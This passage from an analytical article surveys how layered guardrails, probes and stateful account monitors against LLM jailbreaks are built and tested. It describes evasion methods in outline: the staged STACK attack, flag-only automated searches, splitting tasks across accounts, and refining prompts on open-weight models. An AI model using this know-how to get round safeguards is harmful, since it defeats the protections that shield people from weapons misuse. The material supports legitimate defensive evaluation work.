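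McKenzie and colleagues report that a layered guardrail stopped every ordinary attack on a set of weapons-related requests, but a staged attack called STACK succeeded on 71% of the same requests. A developer who had tested only ordinary attacks would have measured a 0% success rate and thought the system close to unbreakable. To reach 71%, the attacker had to know which layer had blocked each attempt. When the researchers developed the attack on one system and used it on another, it succeeded on 33% of requests.

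They recommend giving every refusal the same format and response time, and avoiding publicly available models as filters. They let their guardrail block up to 15% of harmless requests, which gave it an unrealistic advantage, but its models were probably much smaller than commercial ones.

A low attack success rate on a layered system is therefore weak evidence of security unless someone designed an attack for that system. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving the red team extra advantages, since a real attacker might put in much more effort than the red team. It also recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the defences, so that the two groups don't share blind spots.

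### Judging the whole exchange

An output filter that reads only the answer can miss harmful text that makes sense only alongside the prompt. Suppose the theatre's visitor gives every character the name of a fruit and asks which fruit is guilty. The answer "the pear" looks harmless without her list. Anthropic found this kind of weakness in its Constitutional Classifiers, which filtered prompts and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the replacement, an exchange classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt and keeps checking as the model writes.

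The first version cost 50% more to run than the old pair of filters, so they split the work into two stages. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. It costs almost nothing because the model has already done that computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the final score for those exchanges is a weighted sum of the two:

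z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

A false alarm from the probe only triggers a second check, so the developer can make the probe far more sensitive than a filter that refuses requests by itself.

The probe and a text classifier also had less overlap in their errors than two text classifiers did. Pairing the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers, and used less compute.

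Red teamers tried to get each version to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
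| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. It refuses one query in 2,000, compared with about one in 260 for Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers.

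The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. But they found only one vulnerability, and a count that small could be due to chance. If the final system had the same true rate of vulnerabilities per query as the old filters, it would still do at least this well about 15% of the time. Red teamers in the bounty programme also found no universal jailbreak for the previous, two-stage version, but expert red teamers outside the programme later found some, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

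Kramár and colleagues at Google tested similar probes for cyberattack requests. Their probes read the prompt and any earlier turns, but not the answer. These are the error rates for the probe they selected and for two Gemini models instructed to act as filters:

| Filter | Harmless coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
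|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.5% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 20.9% | 33.9% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 26.3% | 42.5% |

False alarm rates vary widely by subject. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about one harmless coding prompt in 300 but one harmless security question in seven. A refusal rate averaged over all traffic can hide frequent false alarms for people who work in a sensitive field.

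Google also combined the two kinds of filter. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide. This error measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a filter can score well and still miss many attacks. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

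### Hundreds of thousands of queries

Hiding which layer blocked a request doesn't stop every search either. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, reports that an automated attack that used only whether each attempt was flagged found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5.

The search took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's, and cost a few hundred dollars for each. It ran on accounts that were exempt from bans. If a company closed each account after 50 flagged prompts, and half of the 660,000 queries were flagged, the attacker would need 6,600 accounts. A limit of 1,000 queries a day per account would spread the search over almost two years on one account, or about a week on a hundred.

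The UK AI Security Institute concludes that better filters alone may not stop such an attack, and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions. Anthropic and OpenAI have added specific countermeasures. The result shows that a filter can fail against a prolonged search, but it does not show that an ordinary customer could complete one.

Bans and rate limits are much less effective against the refinement loops described earlier, which often succeed within a few dozen queries. A company that waits for 50 flags before acting would usually be too late. To stop such a short attack, the guardrail has to detect what a few failed prompts have in common.

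### A memory for each account

Brown and colleagues tested defences with a memory on the same biosecurity questions they had used to show how well decomposition attacks work on strongly guarded models. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

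Llama Guard 3, which checks one prompt at a time, scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the parts of split tasks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76. The harmless prompts in this test were hard to tell apart from the harmful ones because they were also parts of biosecurity questions, though ones that leading models readily answer.

The simplest memory is a rolling window, in which a classifier reads the account's most recent prompts. The theatre's visitor could defeat it by asking a hundred questions about ticket prices after each question about the murder. Brown and colleagues instead kept a buffer of the 30 most suspicious prompts from each account's history, which contained up to 400 prompts in their tests. The questions about the library key would stay in the buffer however many times she asked about ticket prices. A language model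 then read the buffer and decided whether the account was being misused.

With Llama-3-70B as the reader, AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for whole accounts. With the specially trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, probably because a stronger general model is better at connecting clues across prompts. The buffer also beat prompt-by-prompt checking on prompts from PAIR. Harmless filler still raised false alarms considerably for every classifier tested.

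These tests drew prompts from a finished collection. Nobody ran PAIR live against an account that the monitor could close, so the AUC doesn't measure whether the monitor would detect the attacker before the first successful jailbreak. The method also assumes that the company can trace all the prompts to one user.

### Linking prompts across accounts

That assumption fails if the attacker uses several accounts. In a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, attackers used its coding agent against about thirty targets and had separate software divide the work into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic identified the operation later by connecting evidence from different sessions.

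Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tried to make that connection while an attack is still under way. Their monitor handles each request in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor gives the request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The software converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the closest existing cluster of requests. If none is close enough, it starts a new one.
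3. The cluster stores its most suspicious requests, whichever accounts they came from, and discards duplicates.
4. If the new request looks suspicious enough, or the cluster has gathered enough evidence from different sessions, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse.

Comparing each request with a summary of every cluster is much faster than comparing it with every earlier request. About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay, because few reached the last step.

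The researchers tested the monitor on hacking exercises that software had divided among agents on separate accounts, and hid these attacks in ordinary traffic from coding agents and web chats. An ordinary monitor that read one conversation at a time caught nearly every attack whose steps all took place in a single conversation. It caught only about a fifth of those spread over several accounts, at a modest rate of false alarms. These are the results for the spread-out attacks, with both monitors using the same small model:

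| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Linking accounts helped at both levels of traffic. At the higher level, with more lenient settings, the monitor that linked accounts caught 85.0% of attacks and refused 4.30% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor refused 9.01% of harmless conversations to catch as many attacks.

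An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The attacker might have finished most of the work by then, so the number of harmful steps before detection also matters. With the lenient settings, detection took 25.4 steps at the 99th percentile, compared with 37.2 for an ordinary monitor that caught 68.3% of attacks.

This many false alarms would be hard to accept in a commercial product. One test stream had 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones. Refusing 1.47% of the harmless ones means about 400 false alarms, and refusing 4.30% means about 1,170. Real traffic probably contains far more than a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, so an even larger share of refusals would be false alarms. A company might use such a monitor to select cases for human review, and refuse requests automatically only when the evidence is very strong.

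Six red teamers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, with full access to its scores and clusters. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. Careful rewording could scatter an attack over several clusters and delay its detection, so the researchers changed the monitor to check a group of related clusters.

In the exercise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it wasn't designed for. People trying to get past it reused variants of the same prompt in new sessions, even after switching accounts. The monitor flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate stopped rising after a few thousand tokens.

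This is the best evidence so far that refinement produces patterns across prompts that a guardrail can use. A loop such as PAIR keeps the same goal from one prompt to the next, so its prompts may fall into the same cluster even when their wording differs. However, the red teamers were people with their own habits, and prompts from software told to vary them widely might be harder to link.

### Patching after the first success

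A company can also block attacks similar to one that has already succeeded. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) tested this on six kinds of jailbreak, including PAIR, Crescendo and many-shot jailbreaking. From one successful example of each kind, a language model wrote up to 1,000 variations that made other harmful requests. The researchers then trained the input filter on these variations and on harmless prompts.

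Attack success fell by a factor of more than 240 on new prompts of the same kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 on modified versions, such as those using a different cipher. The filter's refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. Across both sets of attacks, the average success rate was 12% after training on the original examples alone and about 1.3% after training with all the variations.

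The weak point is again the lack of an adaptive attacker. Peng and colleagues prepared the test prompts in advance, so PAIR could not refine them against the patched filter. They also assumed that the company can recognise a harmful answer afterwards. If an attack's answers look harmless, as in decomposition, the company may have no obvious first success to learn from.

### What a search costs the attacker

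None of these defences makes jailbreaks impossible, but each can make them take longer. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could measure how long they take. The hypothetical company in the paper checks users' identities, filters prompts and answers, bans repeat offenders, pays for reports of jailbreaks and updates its filters every 24 hours.

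Bans are awkward to test because red teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues suggest two separate tests. In the main one, the company tells red teamers when it would have banned them, lets them continue, and adds a time penalty for each ban. In the other, a second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, and the company uses that time as the penalty. If a new account takes two days and a red teamer would have been banned three times, the company adds six days.

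The results then go into a model of the attacker's progress. Let r be the number of harmful requests an attacker needs, Q the number an unguarded model would answer per day, and E(r) the extra time it takes to get those r requests past the safeguards. If p(t) is the probability that the attacker's whole project succeeds after t days of work,

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Suppose the theatre's visitor wants twenty names, and an unguarded chatbot would give her ten a day. If getting past the safeguards takes another 12 days, she needs 14 days instead of two. The theatre can then ask how many visitors would be willing to spend two weeks getting the names.

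An attacker can avoid much of this difficulty by practising on a model whose weights have been released. The company that released them can't watch what people do with the model or close their accounts. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's red-teaming, the speaker reports much less progress on safeguards where attackers can change the weights and remove the guardrails. Someone could refine a prompt on such a model for months, then send only the finished version to the real target, so a monitor with a memory would have just one prompt to check. An attacker who copies a working jailbreak from the internet has the same advantage.

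A prompt developed on one system may fail on another. STACK's success rate fell from 71% to 33% when the researchers moved it to a different system, and none of the prompts that PAIR found against GPT-4 worked on Claude 2. An attacker whose prompt doesn't transfer has to continue the search on the monitored service, where each failure gives the defender evidence of the attack. Poor transfer is also a reason to keep filter models private, as McKenzie and colleagues recommend. But 33% is still a high success rate when the target's monitor has recorded no earlier failed attempts.

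How much the added time matters depends on the kind of harm. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards, and the risk takes three months to pass the company's limit. That would leave the company time to release a patch or restrict access to the model. The three-month figure is based on example numbers rather than data, and it assumes that a harmful project takes at least two weeks of work and many requests. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. Even if the company then detected the attack, banned the account and patched the filter within a day, it might be too late to prevent the harm.

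## What published guardrail tests measure

To estimate how long its safeguards would delay an attacker, a developer needs tests that include the search for a jailbreak. Most published results give only the share of harmful prompts that a model refused. That share depends on where the prompts came from, how many attempts each request got, and which safeguards were running.

Suppose the theatre tests its chatbot before the season opens. The staff could send 200 known trick questions once each. They could send each question up to k times and record a failure if the chatbot names the culprit even once. They could hire an attacker who reads the replies and can send up to 50 queries per play. Or they could ask an expert to find one trick that works for all twenty plays, and measure how long the search takes.

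| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of prompts | Whether known prompts, including chained or refined ones, still work | What a new search against this target would find |
| Success within k attempts | How much an attacker gains by trying again | Whether reading the replies would have helped |
| Adaptive attacker with a stated budget | What one attack method achieves within that budget | How much of the success comes from feedback, unless there is a baseline without it |
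| Expert time to a universal jailbreak | Roughly how much skilled work a reusable attack takes | Which techniques made the difference |

### Fixed lists of prompts

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a fixed list on biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models, among them one called GPT-Red, wrote the prompts to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI then sent them to its newer models with the production filters off and recorded how often each model refused:

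| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

Part of the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra comes from the choice of prompts. The attackers were trying to beat earlier models, so the list favours prompts that those models answer, while Astra faced prompts written for other models. OpenAI says in the card that it expected the older models to score badly for this reason. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an announcement from two days earlier, gives the cybersecurity figures without that explanation. A fairer comparison would also run the attacker models against Astra and try the resulting prompts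 on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, to check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognize one attacker's prompts. The published scores combine the two halves. If all of Astra's cybersecurity failures came from the unfamiliar attacker, Astra refused only 83% of that attacker's prompts.

The list may well include prompts that refinement loops produced, but no loop runs during the test. A high score therefore shows that old attacks don't transfer to the new model, but not how well the model would resist a new search for attacks.

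Results for a single known technique have the same limit. In July 2026, Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 with a new classifier that blocked the technique behind US export controls "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure doesn't show how much repeated attempts help an attacker. Suppose exactly 1% of attempts get through. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts at one request has a 63% chance of success. If the failures always fall on the same 1% of requests, repeating a request doesn't improve the attacker's chances.

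A model can also do better on a fixed list by refusing more of everything. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it answered only 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. That is probably a good tradeoff for dangerous biology, but the 82.9% would be hard to interpret without the figure for harmless requests.

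### Retries and adaptive attackers

The Astra card also reports a test with retries by Gray Swan, a company that builds red-teaming tools. It tested for prompt injection, in which text that an AI agent reads contains instructions meant to hijack it. Using 1,810 existing attacks, Gray Swan estimated that an attacker allowed 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% of the time against Astra. Because the attacks were already written, these figures reflect the benefit of repeated attempts but not of revising an attack after it fails.

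OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test comes closer to a refinement loop, because the attackers read the model's answers and change strategy over several turns. The model passes at a budget of n attempts only if none of them produces harmful help. OpenAI plots the pass rate against n, which is much more informative than a single percentage. The attackers differed considerably from those used in training, and all three GPT-6 models did better than their predecessors. OpenAI cautions that Luna's scores may partly reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too.

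This test still combines feedback with a shared conversation. Neither of OpenAI's two tests runs a live single-turn loop such as PAIR against Astra, since one uses finished prompts and the other conversations. Both also leave out the production filters.

An outside study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), ran static and iterative attacks on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It used four families of automated attack and made hundreds of thousands of attempts across 7,826 harmful requests. A panel of three judge models re-examined every apparent success and decided by majority vote. Both models resisted most attacks. Static disguises almost never worked, and adaptive, iterative attacks accounted for most of the successes.

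This is good evidence that iterative attacks can succeed where fixed disguises fail, but weaker evidence that feedback is the reason, because iterative attacks normally get more attempts too. The panel re-examined only the apparent successes, so it could remove false ones but could not find harmful answers that the original scoring had missed.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) is the best-known warning against fixed tests. It examined 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with reported attack success rates near zero. It tuned its attacks to each defence, using gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, random search and human red teamers. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

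Like the STACK attack, this shows that a test needs attacks designed for the specific defence. It doesn't show whether refinement works better than repetition, because the new attackers had larger budgets and knowledge of each defence as well as feedback, and random search partly consists of making many attempts.

### Cisco's test of fifteen models

Standard safety benchmarks such as HarmBench use single prompts. In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco researchers Conley and Chang (2026) argue that this understates the risk from persistent attackers. They cite a meta-analysis by Ren and colleagues, which found that scores on static adversarial tests tend to rise with a model's general capability, but scores against dynamic attacks followed it much less closely.

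Conley and Chang compared 15 closed models on 2,006 single prompts each and on a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt between turns. They tested the models without content filters or custom system prompts. These are nine of the 15:

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | +9.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +21.9 |
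| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | +18.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | +55.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% | +19.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | +54.2 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | −26.2 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | −34.7 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | −34.1 |

They conclude that a low single-turn rate is a poor guide to how well a model will resist attacks over several turns, which is clearly right on these two tests. A buyer who looked only at single prompts would rate GPT-5.4 far above Nova 2 Lite, but Nova 2 Lite does better on the multi-turn test.

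But the differences don't measure how much extra turns help an attacker. An attacker with several turns could open with any prompt from the single-turn list, so extra turns can't make a model safer. Yet Amazon's three Nova models look much safer in the multi-turn test. The two sets of attacks must differ in other ways, most likely in their requests and wording. Those other differences could also have widened the gap for Gemini 3 Pro.

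The margins of error are also probably too narrow. Conversations averaged about 4.8 attacks each, and the calculation treats all attacks as independent. With roughly 466 attacks per model, GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate has a margin of about four points either way. If the attacks in one conversation always succeeded or failed together, the margin would be more than twice as wide. Conley and Chang also used the success labels in Cisco's data without rechecking them.

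Turning on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast cut its multi-turn rate from 88.3% to 43.5%. The average rates for the five multi-turn strategies differed much less, ranging from 20.0% for Crescendo to 29.9% for role-play. A tester who compares attack methods without reporting the model's settings could easily attribute to the method a difference that the settings caused.

Neither of Cisco's two tests covers refined single-turn attacks. The single-turn test tried each prompt once, without revision, and in the multi-turn test attackers adapted within a conversation. The success rate of a loop like PAIR could be close to the rate in either column, or above both if the attacker gets enough attempts.

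### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures safeguards by how much effort experts need to get past them. Of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of malicious request. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

The time needed to jailbreak a model depends heavily on the subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the speaker describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful topics. He attributes the difference to companies' investment in protecting a narrow set of subjects. A system card that focuses on those subjects can make a model look robust even if users soon post jailbreaks on other subjects.

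The institute also tested GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. Its red teamers found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn agentic work, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Digital Today reports that the search took about six hours.

OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards. According to its card for GPT-5.6, the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. Penligent, a security vendor, reports in its summary of the same card that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated those specific attacks. The two findings are compatible because a filter can block far more ordinary misuse and still fail against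 an expert looking for a way around it.

Expert time is probably the most useful of these measures for a safety case, but it is very noisy. If an expert has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every hour of work, a single search that succeeds after six hours is consistent with a true average anywhere from under two hours to more than 200. Under the same assumption, one search on each of two equally hard-to-break models would give times at least 40-fold apart about 5% of the time. Real searches are less random, since experts learn as they go, and the institute may have run several searches per model. Publishing the number of searches and the time each one took would let readers judge how noisy the results are.

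A report of a search that found nothing should also state how long the search lasted. If four teams each spent 100 hours without finding a jailbreak, the result would still be consistent with a true rate of one find per 133 hours. A well-funded attacker could search for that long.

Experts also mix techniques freely, so researchers can't tell from the total time whether chaining or refinement helped. If red teamers logged whether each prompt was a new idea, a revision of a failed prompt, a stack of earlier rewrites or a plain retry, researchers could trace each successful prompt back through the search and see whether either technique helped.

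### Testing the complete system

Some of the tests in the Astra card included the production safeguards. Four private red-teaming organisations attacked the system through a special interface that showed which stage had blocked each attempt. This is roughly the information the STACK attack needed, so the testers had a considerable advantage over ordinary users. A jailbreak qualified only if it got help that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then checked how much the jailbreak reduced the model's ability to do the work. None of the organisations found a qualifying jailbreak.

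OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits. OpenAI says it has put mitigations in place and is still testing them. One measured part of the automated work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours on the target model's side alone, equivalent to one processor running for almost 23 years. The attackers could also read Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies. Because this larger search with better access succeeded, the four organisations' result should not be treated as a general success rate of zero.

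OpenAI separately describes account-level defences, under which accounts that reach a risk threshold may face extra monitoring, stricter blocking or a ban. For users it considers high-risk, the monitoring covers more context. The card doesn't report how many attempts an attacker could make before these measures took effect. OpenAI's threat model includes attackers who split a harmful task into permissible steps across sessions and accounts, but its two jailbreak scores don't cover that kind of chaining.

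One model can also have different safeguards under different names. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. A test of Mythos therefore doesn't measure the safeguards a Fable user would face in those subjects.

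In its September 2026 card for the previous versions, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to harmful single-turn requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. Safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved its handling of harmful requests. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

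How reassuring that is depends on what Anthropic counts as "critical". SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 after its launch in June, and that Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since published a draft severity framework and a list of the cybersecurity harms that Fable 5's classifiers are and aren't meant to prevent. Such a list helps outside testers avoid reporting a "success" on something the developer never tried to block.

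Safeguards also change after a test. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred dual-use work such as virology. The change may have had little effect on the most dangerous requests, but a test result from June can't show that. Every published success rate needs a date and safeguard version as well as a model name.

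### A protocol for chained and refined attacks

A better test would compare each technique with the closest attack that lacks it. All the attacks would use the same attacker model, requests and number of queries to the target.

| Attack | Comparison | What a higher success rate would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement, with earlier prompts, replies and scores visible | Fresh prompts, written with no history | The history helps |
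| Several rewrites in sequence | New versions of the best single rewrite | Combining rewrites helps |
| Several steps inside one prompt | The same request reworded without steps | The steps help |
| Parts of a task in separate conversations | The same parts in one conversation | Separating the parts helps |

The first row is the independent-repetition baseline, which controls for the number of attempts, since refinement might otherwise succeed only because it makes more of them. Testers should choose the best single rewrite in practice runs on other requests, because choosing it from the test results would favour a rewrite that happened to be lucky. For divided tasks, a judge has to score the combined result, and every part counts towards the query budget.

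*The Attacker Moves Second* shows that attackers also need time to study the defence before the test begins. The developer should allow the same amount of preparation time for every method, because the comparison is unfair if only the refinement attack gets it.

**Count flags as well as queries.** With account defences on, an attacker may run out of accounts before running out of queries. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, triggers a flag with probability f, and otherwise fails unnoticed. If the company closes the account at the bth flag, the chance of succeeding first is

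1 − (f / (p + f))ᵇ

If a company closes accounts after five flags, an attacker with p = 1% and f = 50% succeeds about 9% of the time. If refinement doesn't raise p but teaches the attacker to avoid wording that triggers flags, so that f falls to 5%, the chance of success rises to about 60%. A test that counted only queries would show no difference between the two attackers. Google's finding that repetition beat refinement came from such a test, so it might not hold on a service that closes accounts.

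A test should use one judge to guide the search and a different one to score the results against the original request, and people should check the successes. This rules out gains that come only from the first judge's mistakes or from prompts drifting away from the original request.

For each request, researchers should publish the number of the attempt that first succeeded, or report that none did. Readers could then calculate the success rate for any smaller number of attempts and see whether refinement helps mainly on hard requests, which a single average can hide.

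Sending each winning prompt to the target 20 times, always in a fresh conversation and from an account with no history, shows whether the prompt works by itself, as the definition of a single-turn attack requires, or succeeded once by luck. With 100 winning prompts, the 2,000 replays would estimate their average success rate to within about two percentage points. The replay rate belongs beside the original success rate because it describes the threat from people who copy a finished prompt instead of searching for one.

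The main run needs the input filter, the model's refusal training, the output filter and the account monitor, all set up as they are for customers. This excludes attacks that work on the bare model but whose output would never reach a user. A second run with the filters off would show which layer blocked the attacks. The developer should also send the same system harmless requests, including questions from people who work in the sensitive field, so that a guardrail can't score well by refusing everyone.

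Outsiders can't run all of this alone, because the developer would close their accounts partway through. If the developer records bans without enforcing them, as Clymer and colleagues suggest, the same data would give the success rate both with and without bans.
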